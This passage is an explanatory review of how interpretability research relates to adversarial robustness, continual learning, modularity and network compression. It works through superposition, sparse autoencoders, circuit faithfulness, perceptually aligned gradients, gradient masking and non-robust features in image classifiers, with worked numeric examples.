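# How interpretability research connects with adversarial robustness, continual learning, modularity and network compression

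## Interpretability and the four problems it overlaps with

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Developers design the training process that sets the network's parameters, but nobody writes down what those parameters do. Four other lines of research also deal with network internals: adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs built to fool the network), continual learning (learning new tasks without losing old ones), modularity (dividing the network into separable parts), and compression (running the network with less memory and computation). Some researchers hold that all four are closely connected to interpretability.

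### What a network computes, and what counts as an explanation

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, its activation. A typical neuron $j$ computes

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big).$$

A neuron multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ji}$, sums the products and adds a constant bias $b_j$. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns a negative total into zero. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Training uses gradient descent, which computes how the error would respond to a tiny change in each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

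The simplest explanation is a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each input pixel affects an output. Often it is just the gradient of the output with respect to the input. It explains a single decision, and it can mislead, because a pixel gets no gradient through a neuron whose input is below zero, even if a larger change to the pixel would change the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates this work on single decisions from "mechanistic" interpretability, which studies features and circuits to learn how a network solves a whole class of problems.

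A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A layer with $m$ neurons produces $m$ numbers, so its activations are a point in an $m$-dimensional space. Researchers usually model features as directions in this space, and the point as a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A network would be easier to interpret if each direction lay along a single neuron. Some neurons in vision models come close to representing a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Monosemantic (single-feature) neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

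### Five features in two neurons

One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two neurons and then reconstruct them. Its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where $x$ lists the five feature values and the five columns of $W$ are the feature directions. When all features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

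An idealised version of that pentagon has five arrows of length 1 in a plane, numbered 1 to 5 around the circle and 72 degrees apart. The overlap of two arrows is their inner product, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for other pairs. A feature's reading is the inner product of the activations with that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, its reading is 1, but the four absent features also get false readings, called interference, of 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two.

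A ReLU removes the negative false readings. Adding a bias of −0.309 before the ReLU removes the small positive ones too, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.691.

| Features present (value 1 each) | Raw readings of features 1 to 5 | After the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 0.309; −0.809; −0.809; 0.309 | 0.691; 0; 0; 0; 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309; 1.309; −0.5; −1.618; −0.5 | 1; 1; 0; 0; 0 |
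| 1 and 3 | 0.191; 0.618; 0.191; −0.5; −0.5 | 0; 0.309; 0; 0; 0 |

In the last row, the layer misses both features that are present and reports one that is not. If each feature appears independently on 10% of inputs, only about 8% of inputs contain two or more, and the layer correctly reads the half of possible pairs that are neighbours. This is why superposition is worthwhile despite these errors when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower limit on the summed squared overlaps of $d$ unit arrows in $m$ dimensions as $d(d-m)/m$. For five arrows in a plane this is 7.5, which the pentagon meets exactly, so no other arrangement could reduce this sum. Real layers have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

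If arrow 1 lies along the first neuron, that neuron responds to all five features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. The reverse inference fails. As Shi and colleagues point out, two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons make both neurons polysemantic with no interference at all. <br>

### Looking for features and circuits in real networks

In the toy layer the arrows are known in advance. In a trained language model they are not, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In its basic form it computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ and then $\hat h = W_d z + b_d$, and training minimises

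$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Training usually holds the columns of $W_d$ at a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making $z$ small and the columns long. Each column of $W_d$ is an estimate of one feature direction. In the pentagon example, an SAE would have to find the five feature directions from pairs of numbers alone.

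There is reason to be cautious about the estimates. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether methods could locate the variables a model needs for a task. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and a method trained on labelled examples did best.

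A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use the example of a model completing "The keys on the cabinet", where "are" should beat "is". They pair this clean input with a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". To test a circuit they run the model on the clean input but feed every connection outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

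$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} .$$

Each term is a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose the full model scores 0.8 on the clean input and −0.6 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.59. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for this level with 1 to 2% of a model's connections. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 32,491 connections. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely.

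A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the ablation (the removal or overwriting of components) is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation often changed the score significantly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size found by four automatic methods. It measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's, and also checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on unseen prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often. A high score is therefore evidence for a circuit, but it does not establish which of two circuits is the better account of the model.

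### The four problems

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated size limit, so that the network errs although the right answer has not changed. In the best-known case, a pattern too faint for a person to notice makes a network label a photograph of a panda, confidently, as a gibbon. The standard defence is adversarial training, which looks for weights $\theta$ that do well on the worst change an attack can find:

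$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $x$ an input with right answer $y$, $L$ the error, and $\delta$ a perturbation no larger than $\varepsilon$. An attack approximates the inner maximum by following the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights using the perturbed inputs. The resulting network is robust but often somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs.

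Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. For example, suppose a neuron with no bias or ReLU outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and its weights start at zero. Task A is to output 1 on the input (1, 1), and gradient descent reaches weights (0.5, 0.5). Task B is to output 0 on the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects the output on that input, so training moves $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5. The output on task A drops from 1 to 0.5. Weights of (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but training on B alone cannot reach them because it never changes $w_2$. Continual learning is the search for training methods that avoid this forgetting.

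Modularity has two meanings that are easily confused. A module can be a group of units with stronger connections to each other than to the rest of the network, or a group that does a separable job. A mixture-of-experts model is divided by design into many sub-networks, the "experts", with a router that sends each piece of input to a few of them. This division doesn't guarantee that any one expert has a job a person could describe, though Sharkey and colleagues suggest this may happen with enough experts and sparse enough routing.

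Compression reduces a network's size or the computation needed to run it while keeping most of its performance. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or connections. A common method removes the weights closest to zero and then trains the remaining ones a little more. Some pruning experiments removed 98–99% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, and if they are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.309 becomes 0.333. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, including the probabilities of wrong answers.

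### The claim that the fields are connected

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and, by their own account, were the first to survey the links between interpretability and these four fields. Their discussion makes the following claims:

- More interpretable networks are more robust to adversarial examples.
- More robust networks are more interpretable.
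- Interpretability tools can help to design adversarial examples, and doing so is a strict check on the tools.
- Adversarial examples can themselves reveal what a network has learned.
- Continual-learning methods that reserve weights or neurons for particular tasks, or restrict how far they may change, make those parts easier to interpret.
- Training a network to be modular, or dividing it into modules afterwards, lets people study it piece by piece.
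- Compression can guide interpretation by clearing away parts that do little, and interpretation can guide compression.

The survey's evidence for these claims is uneven. The first two rest on many experiments. The claim about continual learning rests mostly on argument, since Räuker and colleagues note that research on continual learning methods had not aimed at better interpretations. They also report that dividing trained networks into modules had met with very limited success. On compression, one study they cite found the surviving neurons easier to interpret, but another found no improvement after pruning.

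Stephen Casper, one of the survey's four authors, put the case more strongly in 2023, calling the study of interpretability and the study of adversarial examples inseparable. He thought that adversarial examples mostly exploit real patterns in the data rather than defects in the network, a point that is disputed. He also suggested that parts of a network that do nothing useful are in effect spare modules, which continual learning could use for new tasks. He conceded that there was much less research across these fields than within each of them.

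Interpretability can be connected to another problem in at least three ways, each requiring different evidence. One is a shared cause inside the network. Interference may be such a cause. In the pentagon, it makes the neurons hard to label and also lets an attacker make feature 2 appear by switching on features 1 and 3. If interference causes both problems in large networks, reducing it while holding everything else fixed should ease both. Finding that robust networks have clearer neurons would not be enough to show this, since robust and non-robust networks may differ in many other ways.

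Two fields can also share a calculation. Plotting the gradient of an output with respect to the input produces a saliency map, and a simple adversarial attack uses the same gradient to decide how to alter each pixel. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues observe that a fast formula for scoring the connections in a circuit is essentially identical to an older one for scoring input words. Such matches let researchers apply tools and knowledge of flaws from one field to the other. But the matches are between formulas, so they would hold even if robust networks were no easier to understand.

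Finally, researchers can use one field to test claims from the other, even if the two fields' problems have no common cause. A researcher who says that a neuron detects dogs' ears should be able to build an image that exploits that neuron, and one who claims to have found a circuit should be able to overwrite the rest of the network and keep the behaviour.

A single result can be hard to classify. In some of the work behind the first claim on the list, networks trained with a penalty on large input gradients became both more robust and easier to interpret. To a first approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the input gradient, and a basic saliency map displays $g$. The penalty therefore acts directly on both the map and the response to attack, so the two improvements could be the same change measured twice.

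## Adversarial training and readable gradients

Image classifiers provide the most direct tests of the claims that robust networks are more interpretable and that interpretable networks are more robust, because researchers can plot the input gradient as a picture. This picture usually looks like static when the network has had ordinary training, but often shows the outline of the photographed object when the network has been adversarially trained.

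### Gradients and visualizations of robust networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in a few broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish). They plotted the gradient of the error with respect to each pixel, after only clipping and rescaling the values. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other details that a person would pick out, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no coherent pattern. Gradients that follow such details later became known as perceptually aligned gradients.

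The same researchers then let an attack run far past the size limit used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they had trained one robust network on perturbations of length at most 1 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and they raised the limit to 40 for this attack. The attack often turned an image into something a person would take for another class when run against a robust network, but only seemed to add noise to the original photograph when run against an ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training making a network's output insensitive to changes that people also ignore. The network can then no longer rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. They called the gradient experiments exploratory, and the evidence consists of pictures compared by eye.

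Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one step inside the network, at the activations $R(x)$ of the last layer before the output. They took a photograph $x_1$ and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations matched those of a different photograph $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2 .$$

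With an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the activations came to match closely while the picture still looked like $x_1$, whereas with a robust ResNet-50 the picture came to resemble $x_2$. It did so even when the search started from random noise, and when $x_2$ belonged to a class absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of $\delta$, they could match the robust network's activations closely only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. So adversarial training affected the network well beyond the small neighbourhood of each image that it directly constrains.

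Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximize a single activation in this layer. In ordinary networks, this usually produces meaningless patterns, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network rather than the constraints. The robust networks produced recognizable pictures without these constraints. Different starting images led to the same concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. The team could also add stripes or red limbs to an existing photograph by stopping the search early. These pictures are easier to label, but they don't show that the neurons are monosemantic, because an image that maximizes a neuron's activation may not reveal everything the neuron responds to.

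The robust networks also made more mistakes on unaltered images. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.1% to 57.9%, while accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.2%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.4% on unaltered images and rose from 4.7% to 81.9% under attack.

Readable gradients also appear without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) extended the finding to networks that label every pixel in an image. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) complicates the claimed link between readable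 gradients and robustness. It studied networks trained against very small perturbations, which had readable gradients and were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but were not highly robust.

### An exact link in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, worked out a case in which robustness and a kind of readability are the same quantity. Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z \rangle$, the inner product of the image $x$ with a fixed list of weights $z$. To change the answer, a perturbation $e$ has to move the score by more than $|\langle x, z\rangle|$ in the opposite direction. A perturbation of length $\lVert e\rVert$ can move the score by at most $\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert$, and it achieves this only by pointing along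 $z$ or directly against it. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert} .$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is simply $z$, so $z$ is also the saliency map. Substituting it gives what Etmann and colleagues call the alignment of image and map:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert \nabla\Psi(x)\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

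where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For a two-pixel image (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance and an alignment of 3. Weights of (3, 4) give 5, the largest value possible, and the saliency map is then a copy of the image.

Adding a constant $b$ to the score breaks the equality. With weights (1, 0) and $b = -2$, the score of the same image is 1 and the boundary is only 1 away, but the alignment is still 3. Deep ReLU networks have many such constants in their biases. Around any given input, a ReLU network is linear plus a constant, so Etmann and colleagues could split its score into a part that comes from the image and a part that comes from the biases. They compared the predicted class with its nearest rival and estimated the distance $\tilde\rho$ to the boundary between them, assuming that the network stays linear all the way there. This distance obeys

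$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert} ,$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, $\alpha^\dagger$ is the alignment computed from that gradient, and $\beta^\dagger$ is the biases' contribution to the difference. If the biases contribute little, a distant boundary requires a high alignment. The inequality gives no guarantee in the other direction, and the example with $b=-2$ shows how a well-aligned image can sit close to the boundary.

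To test how far this holds in real networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying robustness by penalizing the input gradient with different strengths. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Among individual images within one network, better-aligned images were farther from the boundary on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. So even if networks with clearer saliency maps are more robust on average, a clear map for one photograph does not indicate that the photograph is hard to attack.

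Alignment is also a crude measure of readability. A map scores higher the more it resembles the whole image, so a copy of the photograph would score highest without showing which part of it determined the model's answer. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with readability, and note that alignment depends on how the image encodes colour.

### Directions that lead away from natural images

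Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compare the gradient with natural images in general rather than with the single input. Almost every arrangement of pixels looks like noise, so natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrangements. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface and produce another plausible photograph, while others leave it. They argue that gradients look meaningful when the network responds much less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

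For example, suppose a classifier scores two-pixel images as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In every natural image the second pixel is 0, and the class is the sign of the first. Because $x_2$ is always 0, ordinary training leaves $w_2$ at its initial value. If the trained weights are (1, 3), the gradient of the score is also (1, 3), which points mostly away from the line on which natural images lie. An attacker can exploit this because the image (2, 0) is only $2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.63, from the boundary. Changing the weights to (1, 0) keeps every answer on natural images the same, but increases that distance to 2 and makes the gradient point along the line.

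Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, two properties of a network are equivalent: a low relative response to off-surface noise, and a gradient that lies along the surface. Noise $u$ changes the score by about $g\cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient. If each pixel's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. Keeping only the part of the noise that leads off the surface reduces this to $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$, where $g_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient pointing off the surface. The ratio of the two is

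$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} ,$$

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. In the two-pixel example it falls from 0.9 to 0.

The theorem does not by itself explain why robust training should lower this ratio. Methods such as adversarial training and gradient penalties are not designed to distinguish between on-surface and off-surface directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the distinction comes from the other part of the training objective, which rewards correct classification. A network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy, but it can become less sensitive to off-surface changes without losing accuracy. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

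Their experiments fit the argument. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or adversarial training. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, supplied an estimate of which directions lie along the surface. To replace judgement by eye, they measured how similar each gradient looked to one from a diffusion model, an image generator that can calculate which pixel changes make an image more probable. The results fell into three stages:

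- With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to off-surface changes than to on-surface ones, and their gradients did not resemble the diffusion model's.
- With more, the off-surface response fell while the on-surface response stayed roughly constant. The gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's, and accuracy remained high.
- With more still, the on-surface response fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less similar again.

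The claim that more robust networks are more interpretable therefore holds only up to a point, at least for gradients measured this way. The measurement is imperfect because it uses a diffusion model in place of an ideal classifier, which nobody has, and relies on another neural network to score similarity. But all three training methods produced the same rise and fall, so the pattern is probably not specific to adversarial training.

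### Penalizing the gradient

The reverse claim is that improving the gradient makes a model robust. To a first approximation, a small perturbation $\delta$ adds $g\cdot\delta$ to the error $L$, where $g = \nabla_x L$ is now the gradient of the error.

If the attacker may change the image by a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change is to move along $g$, which adds $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$ to the error. If the attacker may instead change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change is to move each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every gradient entry has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each pixel adds only 0.001 to the error, but together they add 0.784, or half that if every gradient entry is halved.

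Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimize $L + \lambda\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2^2$, where $L$ is the loss on an input image $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the gradient penalty. A smaller gradient limits how much a perturbation can raise the loss, but only where the loss is approximately linear in the input. A larger perturbation can reach regions where the gradient is different, and the penalty constrains the gradient only at training images.

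Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their networks on images of digits and letters. At large perturbations, the penalized networks generally resisted adversarial examples made for other networks better than adversarially trained ones did, but they still seemed vulnerable to examples made from their own gradients. The researchers also showed 11 people images that attacks had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong digit. Each person named the most plausible and second most plausible digit without seeing the original label.

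| Images and judgement | Gradient penalty | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person's first choice was the wrong digit | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| House numbers: person's first choice was the wrong digit | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the wrong digit plausible or could not recognize any digit. People found the penalized networks' mistakes the most understandable. But the study was a small pilot, and the differences between penalized and ordinary networks in the rate of unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The study also left out adversarially trained networks.

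Ross and Doshi-Velez plotted those networks' gradients and found them only slightly more readable than ordinary ones, which conflicts with what Tsipras and colleagues reported a year later. A difference in training may explain the conflict. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on a mixture of normal images and images altered by a single gradient step, whereas Tsipras and colleagues trained on attacks that take many steps.

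### Masked gradients

A small gradient can also make a network look more robust than it is. The "distilled" networks in the table used a defence called defensive distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. During training, the method divides the network's scores by a constant, here 50, before turning them into probabilities. After training, it skips the division. Suppose there are two classes and the network learned to give the right one a probability of 90%. The scores must differ by $50\ln 9$, or about 110. Without the division, the other class gets a probability of $e^{-110}$, roughly $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use. The error and its gradient are then zero, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the image unchanged.

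Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this happen on two of their three datasets. One-step attacks on the distilled networks usually returned the original image, so the networks looked robust. Adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled them, as did an attack that used the gradient for a chosen wrong class, which does not vanish. The defence had hidden the direction towards the decision boundary without moving the boundary away from the images, a failure known as gradient masking.

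This is why a claim of robustness based on gradients needs to be tested with attacks that don't depend on the same gradients. The large perturbations in Tsipras and colleagues' study are reassuring because following a robust network's gradient eventually turned one class into another, so the gradient did point towards the decision boundary.

### Training for readable gradients directly

A gradient penalty shrinks the very quantity that the attack uses, so it cannot settle whether readable gradients bring robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this by training on the gradient's direction alone. Their objective was

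$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_t \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\; g_t(x)\big)\Big] ,$$

where $f(x)_t$ is the network's score for class $t$ and $g_t(x)$ is a target direction in which the image should come to look more like class $t$. The cosine depends only on the angle between the two, so the added term gives no direct reward for a small gradient. The training used no adversarially altered images.

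The method needs target directions, and taking them from a robust network would have made the test circular. Ganz and colleagues' simplest directions pointed from the current image towards a representative of class $t$, which was a fixed training image, the class average, or the most similar image in the class. They also derived directions from diffusion models.

The resulting networks were considerably more robust than ordinary ones. Ganz and colleagues describe them as comparably robust to adversarially trained networks, and more robust when training data were scarce or when the network was a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained from scratch. Adding the same term to two existing forms of adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% against seen attacks and up to 5.25% against unseen ones.

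This study is the best evidence among these for the reverse claim, because it deliberately changes the gradient's direction and then measures robustness. But the benefit need not come from readability itself. In the two-pixel example, turning the weights from (1, 3) to (1, 0) increases the distance to the boundary from 0.63 to 2, and multiplying the new weights by any constant leaves it at 2. Pointing the gradient along the surface of natural images removes a direction of attack. The networks trained against very small perturbations had readable gradients without much robustness, so a readable map does not show how far away the boundary is.

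### Whether a readable map is a correct one

An edge detector can turn any photograph into a clear outline without using the classifier, so a saliency map's clarity is weak evidence that it explains the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. They did this for the whole network, for one layer at a time, and cumulatively from layer to layer. If the map stays much the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. For a linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do.

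Some popular methods failed. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from guided backpropagation did not depend on the network's weights. Guided backpropagation works like the ordinary gradient calculation but discards negative values at each ReLU, which tends to produce sharp outlines. The review also describes a companion test, which involves training a second network on shuffled labels and checking that its maps differ from the original's.

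The conclusion about guided backpropagation is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. In its experiments, images contained more than one object, but only one determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted that object and passed the test.

Passing the weight test is also only weak evidence that a saliency map is accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a vision transformer's saliency maps and found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights were randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights, which could be true even if they highlight the wrong pixels.

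A stricter check requires images in which the researcher knows which part determines the class. In ordinary photographs, the background may also help predict the class, and then even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it. Srinivas and colleagues made suitable images by adding a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor, and then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger in an adversarially trained network. The robust network's gradient was therefore concentrated on the digit.

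By definition, a plain gradient correctly describes how a network's output responds to tiny changes in its input, whether the network is ordinary or robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez point out that a noisy gradient map may accurately show that a network is sensitive to background pixels, and that smoothing the map can hide this. Adversarial training makes the map clearer by producing a different network, so a clear map of the robust ResNet-50, which has 57.9% accuracy on ImageNet, does not explain how the ordinary one reaches 76.1%.

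All of these experiments used networks that take only images as input. Researchers can run the same tests on vision-language models, which also take in pixels, but results from classifiers may not hold for a model trained on a different task. Language models take in separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, and the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is not an image that people can inspect. Testing the claim in language models requires new definitions of both a small change and a readable gradient.

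## Two explanations of adversarial examples: non-robust features and superposition

Researchers have proposed two explanations of adversarial examples that could also account for the unreadable gradients of ordinary image classifiers. The first is that networks learn patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people don't notice. The second is that superposition makes feature directions in the network overlap, so many small changes to unrelated features can add up to a false reading. If the first is right, part of what a network has learned may mean nothing to people even when researchers describe it accurately. If the second is right, separating the overlapping features should make attacks easier to understand.

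### Useful features that a perturbation can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use the word "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers do. For them it means any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network represents it as a direction. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta$:

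$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. One pixel is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images, so its correlation with the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the attacker can only reduce this to 0.5. A second pixel is 0.02 times the label on every image. Dividing it by 0.02 gives a feature with a correlation of 1, but the attacker can shift that feature by 5, which reduces the correlation to −4. Ordinary training favours the second pixel because it predicts the label better.

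Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each photograph, they took an unrelated one, changed its pixels until the two produced matching activations in the last layer of a robust network, and gave the changed image the first photograph's label. A new network with ordinary training on these images was accurate on the original test photographs and had some robustness. When they used an ordinary network for the matching step instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Whether ordinary training produces a vulnerable network therefore depends partly on the data.

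### Training on mislabelled images

Their second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. For each training image $x$, the researchers chose a target class $t$ and found a slightly altered image that an ordinary network $C$ assigned to $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_C(x', t) .$$

They labelled the altered image $t$ and trained a new network on images made this way. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

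In one version they chose $t$ at random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the new label. In the other, the original class determined $t$. For instance, every cat image might be labeled "dog", so that cat shapes predict the label "dog" perfectly in training but lead to the wrong label on ordinary photographs. They then tested the networks on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

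| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the experiment that reached 43.7%, a network that had learned only the visible shapes would have got almost every test photograph wrong, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

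Non-robust features could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which researchers call transfer. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the version of the dataset with fixed new labels. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from this dataset. Stephen Casper considers transfer in general inconclusive evidence, since networks trained for the same task could also learn the same mistakes.

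### Leaked cues and constructed bugs

The perturbations might also have contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. When the new labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but each attack shifts it 0.1 towards the new label, creating a weak correlation that a network can learn. When the new labels are fixed, a cat relabelled as a dog still has a value of 0.9, which indicates a cat and contradicts the new label.

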